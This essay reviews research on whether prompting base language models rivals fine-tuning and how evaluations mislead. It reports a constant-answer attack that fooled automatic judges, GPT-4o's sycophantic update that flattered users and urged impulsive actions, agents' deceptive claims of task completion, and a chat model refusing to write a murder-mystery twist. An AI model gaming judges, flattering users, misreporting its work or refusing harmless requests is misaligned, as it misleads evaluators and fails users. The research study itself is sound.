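*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), an early study of fine-tuning on another model's answers, describes the opposite case, in which a cheap method looks better than it is. The researchers trained small base models to imitate ChatGPT. Their main dataset came from about 50,000 conversations that people shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on public Discord channels.

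About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. That figure includes ties as wins, but it suggested that a model with 13 billion parameters had come close to ChatGPT.

Tests with answer keys gave a different result. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter base model LLaMA scored 20, its imitation version scored 15 and ChatGPT scored 31. The 7-billion-parameter model's score dropped from 17 to 10. More imitation data brought little or no improvement on this test or on tests of general knowledge and programming.

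The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time, the imitation model with the most training data did so 81% of the time, and a second answer from ChatGPT did so 83% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that raters without expert knowledge or plenty of time had missed errors in confident, well-organised text. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends, so a model judge would not have exposed the problem.

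When the team trained the 13-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test, its score rose to 27. The model had failed earlier because broad imitation gave it little practice at that task, not because of a general limit on fine-tuning.

The study changed weights rather than prompts, but the worry applies even more to prompting. A few examples in a prompt can teach a base model to write lists and sound authoritative, but they can hardly add factual knowledge unless one of them happens to contain the answer. We therefore can't tell from Han's high win rates how much of ChatGPT's accuracy the model picked up along with the style of the example answers. Lin and colleagues, whose work a later section describes, deliberately rewrote their examples in a particular style.

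### A constant answer that won

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) ran an extreme test of automatic judges by submitting a "model" that returned the same text to every prompt. A person reading its output would have given it no wins, but with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it had a win rate of 76.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard.

Length control raised the constant answer's win rate to 86.5% because the answer was short. The best model that the benchmark's maintainers had verified had a win rate of 57.5%.

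This was a deliberate attack that made the judge misread what it was comparing, and reading twenty of the answers would have exposed it. Constant answers that flattered the judge or claimed to be high quality won less than 1% of the time. The experiment therefore isn't evidence that ordinary prompted or fine-tuned models win with irrelevant answers, but it does show that a high win rate, even after a statistical correction, cannot by itself establish that a model answered the questions.

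### When users preferred the flattering model

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

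The update combined several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that the user ratings had probably contributed to the increase in sycophancy, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

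Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests gave generally good results, and people seemed to like the new model in an A/B test, which gives the model to a small group of users and compares their reactions. The A/B measures included thumbs ratings, usage and side-by-side preferences, which are the kind of data used to calculate win rates. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model because of the positive signals from users.

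The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it also began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to change training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

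In this case, calibrating a model judge against human verdicts would not have helped, because the preferences already came from people. The users in the A/B test accurately reported that they liked the answers, but they could not easily tell whether an answer had encouraged a bad decision or whether the model would have agreed just as warmly with the opposite view.

### What adjustment can repair

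A regression can remove the average effect of a measured feature, such as length, lists or emoji. It works best when the two models' answers overlap on that feature. If a prompted model's answers are nearly always shorter than the fine-tuned model's, few pairs have similar lengths, and the adjusted win rate depends mostly on the assumed relationship between length and winning.

The safer method is to make the answers alike before the judge compares them. Hu and colleagues match each tested answer with a reference answer in the same length range. In a direct comparison, a researcher can ask both models for the same length and format, then check that they complied. If the fine-tuned model's lead disappears, presentation probably explains most of it. Varying the style of the in-context examples while keeping their content the same would show how much of the prompted model's win rate comes from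 the style it copied.

None of this can detect a false statement in a well-written answer. That requires an answer key or an expert judge. Sycophancy also needs its own test. One such test asks the same question twice, with the user leaning towards opposite answers, and counts how often the model changes its answer to match.

Users may well vote for a model that falsely claims success if they don't notice that the claim is false. Leaderboards have begun to measure some behaviour separately from preference. In October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which counts unauthorised actions, false attributions and deceptive claims of task completion in real sessions with AI agents.

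## What did the first human comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning find?

In 2021 and 2022, before language models became the usual judges, OpenAI and Anthropic paid people to compare early assistants. These raters liked a base model considerably more when it had a good prompt, and training on human preferences improved their ratings further. The comparisons were not always fair to the prompted models, and one study introduced a method that combines prompting and fine-tuning.

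### A contest to prompt GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 in two forms. Plain GPT-3 received only the user's request. Prompted GPT-3 also received a prefix containing examples, meant to get it to follow instructions. Two team members competed to find a good prefix. Each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and entered their two best attempts. The team chose the prefix that gave GPT-3's answers the highest reward model score on a separate set of prompts.

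Choosing the prefix with the reward model, a stand-in for the labellers, probably helped the prompted model. But only four candidates were tried, and a longer search might have found a better one. The two sides also had very unequal resources. InstructGPT's training used the work of about 40 contractors, and its final stage took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing. That was under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3, but vastly more than it takes to write a prefix.

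Labellers compared each model's answers with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which Ouyang and colleagues chose as the reference because its performance was middling. The ranking from worst to best was plain GPT-3, prompted GPT-3, the SFT model, and the models trained with RLHF. In direct comparisons of the largest models, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time (±3 points) and to prompted GPT-3's 71% of the time (±4).

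Many of these labellers had also produced InstructGPT's training data, so the model might have learned the preferences of the people judging it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group who had produced none of the data, and this group's preferences were similar to the first's.

### How much of the gap the prompt closed

InstructGPT's 85% win rate against plain GPT-3 is an Elo lead of 301 points, and its 71% win rate against prompted GPT-3 is a lead of 156. On the Elo scale, then, the prompt closed nearly half of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, though given the margins of error, the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 60%. The drop in win rate looks smaller because the same change in strength moves a win rate less when the win rate is already high. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, prompted GPT-3 would have beaten plain GPT-3 about 70% of the time.

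Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions, using about a million examples from each. Labellers rated both models about level with prompted GPT-3, and rated the SFT model, which had about 13,000 training prompts, above all three. Ouyang and colleagues think the public collections had too little variety and too much classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for.

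### Test prompts written for the other model

The main test prompts came from customers using earlier versions of InstructGPT, who could write plain instructions because those models followed them. Ouyang and colleagues warn that such prompts probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage.

Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test on prompts that other customers had sent to GPT-3. These prompts generally weren't instructions and were worded to suit a base model. The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. They left prompted GPT-3 out of this second test because the customers' prompts already suited GPT-3, so there is no figure comparable to the 71% for these prompts.

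In a sense, the customers had done the prompting themselves, each for their own task. The second test therefore compared prompting with fine-tuning under conditions that favored the base model, and fine-tuning still won. Nobody knows how much effort the customers had put into their prompts, so the test doesn't show how fine-tuning compares with the best possible prompts.

### Toxicity followed a different order

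Ouyang and colleagues also had the models continue passages from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing whether a model writes abusive text. They ran the test with and without an instruction to be safe and respectful, and labellers rated the continuations of 1,729 openings.

When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two were about equally toxic. When the researchers asked for toxic text, an automatic detector rated InstructGPT's output much more toxic than GPT-3's. Fine-tuning had made the model more responsive to instructions, so its effect on toxicity depended on the instructions.

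The SFT model was the least toxic of the three largest models in this test, but labellers liked its continuations least. Its text also followed least well from the openings, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it wrote very short or broken replies. A model can avoid offensive text by writing very little, so neither the preference ranking nor the toxicity ranking could replace the other.

### Fourteen conversations in place of training

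*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) appeared a few months before InstructGPT's results and studied how well a prompt alone could align a base model. The team tested Anthropic models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The prompt was a set of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it without much planning before the team had built any of its tests, and they never tuned it to raise the scores.

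The team wrote about 200 test items, roughly 50 each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other behaviour. Each item paired a question with a better and a worse reply, and the test measured which reply the model assigned a higher probability, after adjusting for each reply's probability without the question. Larger models did better even with no prompt. The prompt raised scores and made them improve faster with model size. It also raised scores on the harmlessness items, although none of its 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation.

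These scores measure how well a model recognises a good reply, which is easier than writing one. The models did best on the honesty items, which Askell and colleagues found "a bit ironic" because the same models made things up when people talked to them.

The toxicity test used an automatic detector to score 25 short continuations of each of 1,000 openings. Without the prompt, larger models were more toxic. The prompt reduced toxicity, and on openings that were already toxic, it helped larger models more, with the clearest reduction starting at about 12 billion parameters.

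The 14 conversations may not account for all of this reduction. The researchers gave the prompted models each opening inside a request for help finishing the sentence in a non-toxic way, while the unprompted models received only the opening. The comparison therefore combines the effect of the example conversations with that of an explicit request. Ouyang and colleagues' results suggest that such a request can have a large effect, at least on a fine-tuned model.

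Among models with extra training on code, the prompt also lowered the smaller models' scores on two tests of writing Python functions, but it raised the scores of those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Testing only small models would have suggested that prompting a model to be a good assistant makes it less capable.

### Six thousand human choices

Askell and colleagues then had crowd workers talk to two models at once. The workers asked for help with any text-based task, saw one reply from each model at every turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. The researchers randomised the position of the replies and slowed the faster model to match the slower one, so that workers could not tell the models apart by speed. They collected about 6,000 choices.

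Every model in this experiment had a prompt or, in two cases, had been trained based on one. Askell and colleagues left out plain base models because these would probably not have kept to the conversation format or stopped at the right place. In their introduction, they report that people significantly preferred prompted models, but the human comparisons only support conclusions about which prompted models people preferred.

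| Preferred model | Other model | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, full prompt | 3B, full prompt | 66% |
| 52B, full prompt | 3B, full prompt | 66% |
| 52B, full prompt | 13B, full prompt | 55% |
| 13B, full prompt | 13B, one conversation | 56% |
| 52B, full prompt | 52B, one conversation | 53% |

The Elo scores rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then hardly changed. Askell and colleagues did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable. They attributed the similar scores to the test conditions, in which workers had only simple instructions and a financial incentive to finish quickly.

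If that is right, the small advantage of a prompt with 14 conversations over a prompt with one is hard to interpret. The extra 13 conversations may have done little for a large model, or workers who could barely distinguish a 52-billion-parameter model from one a quarter of its size may also have missed most of the longer prompt's improvements.

### Why Anthropic expected prompting to fall short

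Askell and colleagues considered the prompt a useful baseline but did not expect it to produce a fully aligned assistant. They were mainly concerned that a prompt may only lead a model to imitate some blend of its pretraining text, which would keep it from doing better than the people who wrote that text.

An honest model has to describe its own abilities correctly, but imitating honest people doesn't teach it what those abilities are. For example, a humble expert in the training text might truthfully say that they can book a flight. A model that imitates the expert may imply that it can too, although it has no way to book anything. Fine-tuning on imitation alone would have the same problem. Training on preferences could reduce it, but only if the judges notice the false claims.

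They also expected developers to train advanced models with a mix of methods, including reinforcement learning, and doubted that prompts designed for a pure text predictor would work on those models. Developers did use such a mix, but they also trained the models to follow system prompts.

Askell and colleagues thought, though, that prompting could be better than fine-tuning when the dataset is very small, because training on a text has a different effect from conditioning on it (placing it in the prompt).

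### Training a model to act as if it had read the prompt

Suppose the text is the list of numbers from 1 to 63. A model with this list in its prompt will confidently continue with 64. A model trained on the list will not start at 64 when given an empty prompt, because it learned from the list that such texts begin with 1. If someone starts a sequence of numbers, the trained model will recognize the pattern and continue counting.

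Training on the 14 conversations would likewise make a model more likely to produce conversations like them. Placing them in the prompt makes the model behave as though it had just finished the fourteenth and was starting the next. Askell and colleagues wanted this second effect without the prompt itself, which left room for only about 1,500 more tokens in a context window of 8,192. Their solution was context distillation, which trains a model to make the same predictions without the prompt as it made with it. The training minimises this loss:

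L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

- **C** is the prompt, which stays fixed.
- **X** is text from a large general collection.
- **p₀(X | C)** is the probability that the original model gives to the text when the prompt comes before it.
- **p_θ(X)** is the probability that the model in training gives to the same text without the prompt. The training adjusts its weights, θ.
- **D_KL**, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. It is zero when they are identical.

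Suppose that, at one point in a text, the prompted model gives "Sure" an 80% chance of being the next token and "What" a 20% chance, while the model in training gives each 50%. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.19. Training lowers the divergence by moving the second model's probabilities towards 80% and 20%. In the counting example, the model would learn to predict 64 from an empty prompt.

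In practice, the researchers took half of the text from general pretraining data and half from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, with the answers labelled as the assistant's. They ran the prompted 52-billion-parameter model over this text and saved the probabilities of its 50 most likely next tokens at each position, grouping all other tokens into one category. Then they trained models of every size to match these probabilities. The smaller models therefore learned from a larger model's response to the prompt, whereas in the formula the teacher and the student start out as the same model.

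Askell and colleagues report that crowd workers preferred the fully prompted models to the distilled ones about 53% of the time. Their results table implies 54% at both 13 and 52 billion parameters. They call this weak evidence that distillation lost something. If they spread the 6,000 choices evenly over the 14 pairs of models, each result would have a standard error of about 2.4 points.

Distillation's advantage over ordinary training on the 14 conversations was also smaller than the counting example suggests. When the researchers added two short conversations as a prompt after either kind of training, most of the difference on their 200 test items disappeared. Those two conversations were enough to show the ordinarily trained model which situation it was in, just as the first few numbers are enough to start the model in the counting example counting.

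Context distillation changes the weights, so it is fine-tuning. But nobody writes new answers or ranks any, and the training target comes entirely from the prompt and the model's existing abilities. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes it as "much more like simple prompting". Because distilling a prompt also changes the weights, that change alone is not enough to explain cases where RLHF beats a prompt. The information in thousands of human preferences is a more likely cause.

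Researchers still use the method. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) notes that it normally needs a separate training run for every new prompt, and both this paper and *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) try to make it faster. *Doc-to-LoRA* recommends the method as a way to add knowledge or behaviour without the expensive data collection that SFT needs. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the model writes answers without the prompt and learns to match the prompted teacher's probabilities on them, which gives it practice in correcting its own mistakes.

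A distilled model still differs from a prompted one. *When Context Returns* (2026) found that putting the original prompt back after distillation can make a model perform worse than it does without the prompt.

### What RLHF added to a distilled prompt

Bai and colleagues started RLHF from context-distilled models, so comparing a model before and after RLHF comes close to comparing a prompted model with a fine-tuned one. They collected preferences from crowd workers in separate conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained one set of models on a fixed collection of these preferences. They trained another set in repeated rounds, each time collecting new preferences from workers who talked with the latest models.

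Workers clearly preferred the RLHF models, and the repeatedly updated ones most of all. Bai and colleagues plotted the gap both in Elo scores and in win rates against the 52-billion-parameter distilled model. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 200 means winning 76%.

Several design choices could have widened the gap. One was that Bai and colleagues left out comparisons on which a worker was unsure. For example, if workers preferred the RLHF model in 60 comparisons, preferred the other model in 20 and were unsure about 20, the RLHF model's win rate would be 75% with the unsure comparisons left out and 70% with each counted as half a win.

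The sampling method may also have favoured RLHF, because it was chosen to suit the RLHF models and may not have been the best one for the distilled models. The earlier study used top-p sampling, in which a model chooses only among the most likely tokens. Bai and colleagues turned this off for all models after finding that workers preferred the RLHF models without it. They noticed that the distilled models' Elo scores were closer together than the prompted models' scores had been in 2021, and thought the change in sampling was the main reason.

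The Elo scores also did not predict every win rate. In ordinary conversations, workers found the model trained only for helpfulness more helpful than the one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But when Bai and colleagues compared each model with paid human writers, workers preferred the helpfulness-only model's responses to the writers' 51% of the time, and the other model's 56% of the time. The writers supplied the prompts for this test, and Bai and colleagues suspect that these prompts differed from the workers' usual conversations.

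The workers who judged the answers were also fallible. Anthropic's researchers agreed with them on only about 63% of comparisons, and the workers often preferred answers with broken web links.

In two tests with answer keys, examples in the prompt helped more than RLHF. The first test used HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, and base models with extra training on code. RLHF slightly improved the larger models, but prompting the base model with example conversations, including a couple about code, improved it more. The human preference data used for RLHF contained almost nothing about programming.

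The second test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common false beliefs. Bai and colleagues compared the scores of models with and without example questions and answers in the prompt. Adding relevant examples to a base model's prompt raised its score slightly more than twice as much as RLHF on tens of thousands of human preferences did without examples.

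## Can a short prompt make a base model match its chat version?

Anthropic's 14 example conversations totaled about 4,600 words. In December 2023, Lin and colleagues reported that two base models given a 671-word prompt scored higher than their developers' chat versions. They named the method URIAL, for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment". When other researchers tested the prompt in 2024 on more models and with follow-up questions, the chat versions usually did better, often by a wide margin.

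### Comparing the two models token by token

Lin and colleagues first measured how often a chat model chooses a different token from its base model. They compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 1,000 prompts:

1. The chat model answered each prompt, always taking its most probable token.
2. At every position in that answer, the base model received the prompt and everything the chat model had written so far, and ranked the possible next tokens.
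3. The researchers recorded where the chat model's actual choice stood in the base model's ranking.

The chat model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Across three pairs of models, only 5% to 8% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. These were mostly stylistic words, such as "Hello", "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or words that begin a refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot". In one answer, the word "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length were the base model's first choices. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

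Lin and colleagues concluded that base models already have the knowledge to answer and that fine-tuning mainly teaches an assistant's style, a claim the next section examines. Their conclusion also suggested that if base and chat models differ mainly in a few stylistic tokens, a prompt full of those tokens might be enough to make a base model match its chat version without fine-tuning.

### Why the other tokens can matter

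The test made agreement more likely because the base model did not write its own answer. At each step, it predicted the next token after text the chat model had already written. Even with 77.7% agreement, the base model's top choice would differ at about 45 positions in a 200-token answer. If agreement were equally likely at every position, the base model would reproduce the first ten tokens only 8% of the time (0.777¹⁰). The true figure is probably lower because the early tokens differ most.

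When Llama 2 7B wrote its own answers with only a simple question-and-answer template, they received an average rating of 2.90 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the chat version. The finished answers differed greatly in rating despite the high agreement on tokens.

Some tokens are almost inevitable given the previous token. For example, Llama's vocabulary splits "Siegel", the surname of one of Superman's creators, into "Sie" and "gel", and any competent model will write "gel" after "Sie". Such tokens raise the agreement rate but are weak evidence of how the models answer questions.

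Some tokens determine the rest of the answer. Lin and colleagues asked the models whether Facebook's parent company had changed its name. Mistral's fine-tuned 7B model began with "No" and was wrong, while the prompted base model began with "Yes" and correctly named Meta. If the base model had been given the opening "No, Facebook", it would probably have continued the denial, so a count of the tokens on which the models disagree might include only one from this answer.

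A ranking also doesn't show how confident the model is. Suppose both models rank the right token first, but the base model gives it a 40% chance and the chat model gives it 95%. This counts as agreement, but at a temperature of 1 the base model will pick a different token 60% of the time.

*The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the token comparison on models trained for mathematics and reasoning. Reinforcement learning changed the base model's predictions less than SFT did, and the paper attributes the gains from reinforcement learning to "minimal but strategically placed changes". Changing a small number of tokens can apparently produce a large improvement.

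### Three restyled examples

URIAL's prompt opens with instructions adapted from Meta's suggested system prompt for Llama 2's chat version. They call for helpful, honest, well-structured and engaging answers and allow the assistant to refuse. Three fixed examples follow, in which users ask how best to torture a friend who stole money, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and what the common types of renewable energy are.

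Lin and colleagues rewrote the answers in ChatGPT's style. Each begins with a greeting. Two continue with a numbered list, with a short heading and an explanation for each item, and end with an invitation to ask more questions. In the answer about torture, the assistant declines, acknowledges the user's anger and suggests reporting the theft.

To test the effect of this style, they also gave Llama 2 7B plainer prompts. One used ordinary example answers. For another, they retrieved the most similar questions from a collection of 800,000 pairs, much as Han had done.

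| Prompt given to the Llama 2 7B base model | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Question-and-answer template only | 2.90 |
| Ordinary examples | 3.18 |
| Retrieved examples | 3.72 |
| URIAL, three examples | 4.33 |
| URIAL, eight examples | 4.37 |

The average covers six qualities: helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. More than half of URIAL's lead over retrieval came from safety, where it scored 4.29 and retrieval scored 2.17. This is unsurprising because one of URIAL's three examples shows the model how to refuse, and its instructions include a request for safe answers. On the other five qualities, URIAL averaged 4.34 and retrieval 4.03.

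### The ratings and the human comparisons

The test set had 1,000 prompts. GPT-4 rated the answers to the 800 ordinary prompts on the first five qualities, and ChatGPT rated the answers to the 200 malicious prompts for safety.

| Base model | URIAL, all six qualities | Chat version, all six | URIAL, without safety | Chat version, without safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 | 4.34 | 4.36 |
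| Mistral 7B | 4.63 | 4.44 | 4.58 | 4.38 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 | 4.69 | 4.60 |

Longer answers can't explain the 70B model's result, because its prompted answers averaged 171 words and the chat version's averaged 258. Mistral's prompted answers were longer than its chat version's, averaging 186 words compared with 155.

People also compared answers to 100 of the prompts and could call a tie. They preferred prompted Mistral 20.0% of the time and its fine-tuned version 8.9%, with ties on the other 71.1%. For Llama 2 70B, the corresponding figures were 16.5%, 8.4% and 75.1%. Counting ties as half, the prompted models' win rates were 55.6% for Mistral (95% interval about 50% to 61%) and 54.1% for Llama 2 (about 49% to 59%). These results support rough equality on these prompts better than a clear win for prompting.

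One published example casts doubt on GPT-4's ratings. A user asks for a great twist for a murder mystery. Llama 2 70B's chat version refuses, on the grounds that murder mysteries may cause harm, and suggests a scavenger hunt. The prompted base model lists ten twists, but the last five differ only in whether the killer was previously considered a victim, a witness, a suspect, a red herring or a minor character. GPT-4 praised the answer's "10 unique ideas" and gave it full marks for all five qualities. The prompted model deserved to win, but by less than its perfect score suggests.

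The system prompt may also have contributed to the refusal. Lin and colleagues gave each chat model the system prompt its developer recommended, and they acknowledge that such prompts might make a model prioritize safety.

"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs", the paper that introduced URIAL, suggests that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need fine-tuning. The prompted models were weak at coding and mathematics in the paper's tests. The paper presents URIAL partly as a research tool, which could show how good a base model was becoming during pretraining without fine-tuning each version.

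### Nine models and a follow-up question

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on nine base models, including the unreleased base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI let them use. They ran the models on MT-Bench and had GPT-4 rate the answers to each task's first question and follow-up from 1 to 10.

| Base model | First question, URIAL | First question, chat version | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, chat version |
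|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

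The chat versions led by an average of 0.8 points on first questions and 2.0 on follow-ups. On first questions, URIAL won only with Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, the two models with which Lin and colleagues had got their best results. Seven of the nine URIAL results come from the URIAL project's own public repository, so a poor reimplementation can't explain the gap.

GPT-4 had the largest gap on follow-ups. It was also the judge, so it may have scored answers from its own model family too highly, but such a bias is unlikely to account for four points.

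Coding and mathematics contributed a good deal to the gap, which is consistent with Lin and colleagues' caution. Over both turns, Llama 3 70B with URIAL scored 4.35 on coding against the chat version's 7.85, and 3.80 on mathematics against 7.35. The scores on humanities questions were closer, at 8.00 against 10.00. GPT-4's base model instead trailed its chat version by four points on humanities and less than one on mathematics.

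### Follow-up questions need their own examples

Lin and colleagues said URIAL could handle longer conversations, and showed one about a Bloody Mary. URIAL continues a conversation by adding each completed exchange to the prompt as if it were another example. None of the three original examples has a second question that depends on the first, so the base model may treat a follow-up as a new, unrelated request. In the Bloody Mary conversation, the model outputs "Hello!" again partway through. When the user asks for a new name for the drink, seven of the model's ten suggestions contain "Bloody Mary".

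Zhao and colleagues tested the obvious remedy. They had GPT-4o write follow-up questions and answers so that the examples showed conversations of two turns.

| Prompt | Follow-up score, Mistral 7B v0.2 | Follow-up score, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5.68 | 5.17 |
| URIAL | 5.55 | 5.31 |
| URIAL with two-turn examples | 5.68 | 6.44 |
| URIAL and three more two-turn examples | 6.31 | 6.71 |
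| Chat version | 7.21 | 7.73 |

The best prompt closed about half of the gap. It put the single-turn and two-turn examples in separate, labeled groups, and follow-up scores were lower without the labels. Using six extra two-turn examples instead of three did not help further. The large gap in the main results was therefore partly due to the prompt used there, but a better prompt did not eliminate it.

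### How much did the decoding settings do?

URIAL's published results used a temperature of zero and a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens it has already written. Zhao and colleagues applied the same settings to Mistral 7B v0.2 without any examples. With these decoding settings alone, the base model scored 6.61 on the test's first questions, close to URIAL's 7.00.

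Raising the temperature hurt the unprompted base model badly. With URIAL, the model tolerated higher temperatures better, but its answers still got worse at a temperature of 1 when it could sample from all tokens. The chat version did about equally well under every setting. Zhao and colleagues infer that fine-tuning reshapes the probabilities so that even a randomly sampled token is usually a good one. A comparison of top-ranked tokens can miss this difference in confidence.

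Their other results limit the finding to MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval 2, the same base model won 2.9% of the time with no examples and 12.0% with one good example. Lin and colleagues also used a temperature of zero throughout, and the examples made a large difference on their prompts. Decoding settings can stop a base model from rambling or looping, but how much the examples add depends on the test.

### What the model takes from the examples

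Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the prompt in turn. The written instructions made little difference, whether or not the prompt included the examples. Each additional example raised the score on first questions and lowered it on follow-ups.

They then broke the link between the questions and the answers:

| Contents of URIAL's three examples | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
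| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Each answer moved to the next question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| A random answer from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| A random answer from another category | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 |

(The same base model scored 6.61 in one experiment and 6.52 in another, which gives an idea of how much the judge's ratings vary.)

Three answers without their questions worked almost as well as the complete examples, which supports Lin and colleagues' view that the model picks up a manner of answering. But the content still matters, because pairing answers with the wrong questions worked worse than giving no examples. Earlier research on classification had found that wrong labels in the examples barely matter. But an open-ended answer has to fit its question, and mismatched examples presumably teach the model that it doesn't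 have to.

The effects were stronger with six examples than with three. Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.81 with correct question-answer pairs, 6.98 with answers alone, and 2.13 with answers shifted by one question, close to the minimum score of 1.

### More examples, or better ones

A natural response to URIAL's shortfall is to fill more of the context window with examples. Zhao and colleagues drew theirs from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 questions and answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. About 50 examples fit in Mistral's prompt and more than 200 fit in Llama 3.1's.

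Scores on first questions rose up to about 20 examples and then levelled off, though Llama's declined slightly beyond 100. Scores on follow-up questions kept falling as the number of single-turn examples grew, and dropped below those of the unprompted base model. Lin and colleagues had found little overall benefit in going from three examples to eight. The new experiments show somewhat more room for improvement, provided the examples are good.

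Choosing examples carefully was more efficient. In a greedy search, Zhao and colleagues tried each of 100 SkillMix examples as a fourth example, kept the one that gave the highest MT-Bench score, and repeated the process for a fifth and a sixth. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 6.95 with URIAL to 7.61 with one selected example and 7.81 with three, compared with 8.27 for its chat version. Mistral's score rose from 7.00 to 7.52 with one selected example, and the next two didn't raise it further.

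These gains are probably overstated. The search chose examples by their results on the same 80 tasks used for the final score, although the judge was GPT-4 Turbo in the search and GPT-4 in the final test. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues ran the selected prompts on AlpacaEval 2, where the improvement was smaller and less regular. The figures below are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

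| Prompt | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| URIAL | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| URIAL and one selected example | 7.5% | 8.6% |
| URIAL and three selected examples | 8.6% | 8.2% |
| Three random SkillMix examples | 12.5% | 11.6% |
| Ten random SkillMix examples | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| Fifty random SkillMix examples | 13.8% | 15.5% |

Randomly chosen SkillMix examples beat the prompts found by the search. The SkillMix examples may simply be better for this test, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote their answers, supplied the reference answers and judged the comparison. A base model that copies GPT-4 Turbo's style could therefore have an advantage that it would lose with another judge.

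These are among the few win rates in this line of research. The table has no row for a chat model because the paper gives no win rate for one. In the summary of their 2025 conference version, Zhao and colleagues say that URIAL also trails fine-tuning on AlpacaEval 2, but they give no figure. As a rough comparison, the base version of Mixtral 8x22B with URIAL won 14.8% of the time, while Dubois and colleagues had measured 23.7% for the chat version of Mixtral 8x7B, a smaller model from the same developer.

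### The same examples in a prompt and in training

An official chat model differs from a base model prompted with URIAL both in having its weights changed and in learning from far more data. Zhao and colleagues separated these two differences by using the same SkillMix examples in the prompt and as training data for SFT.

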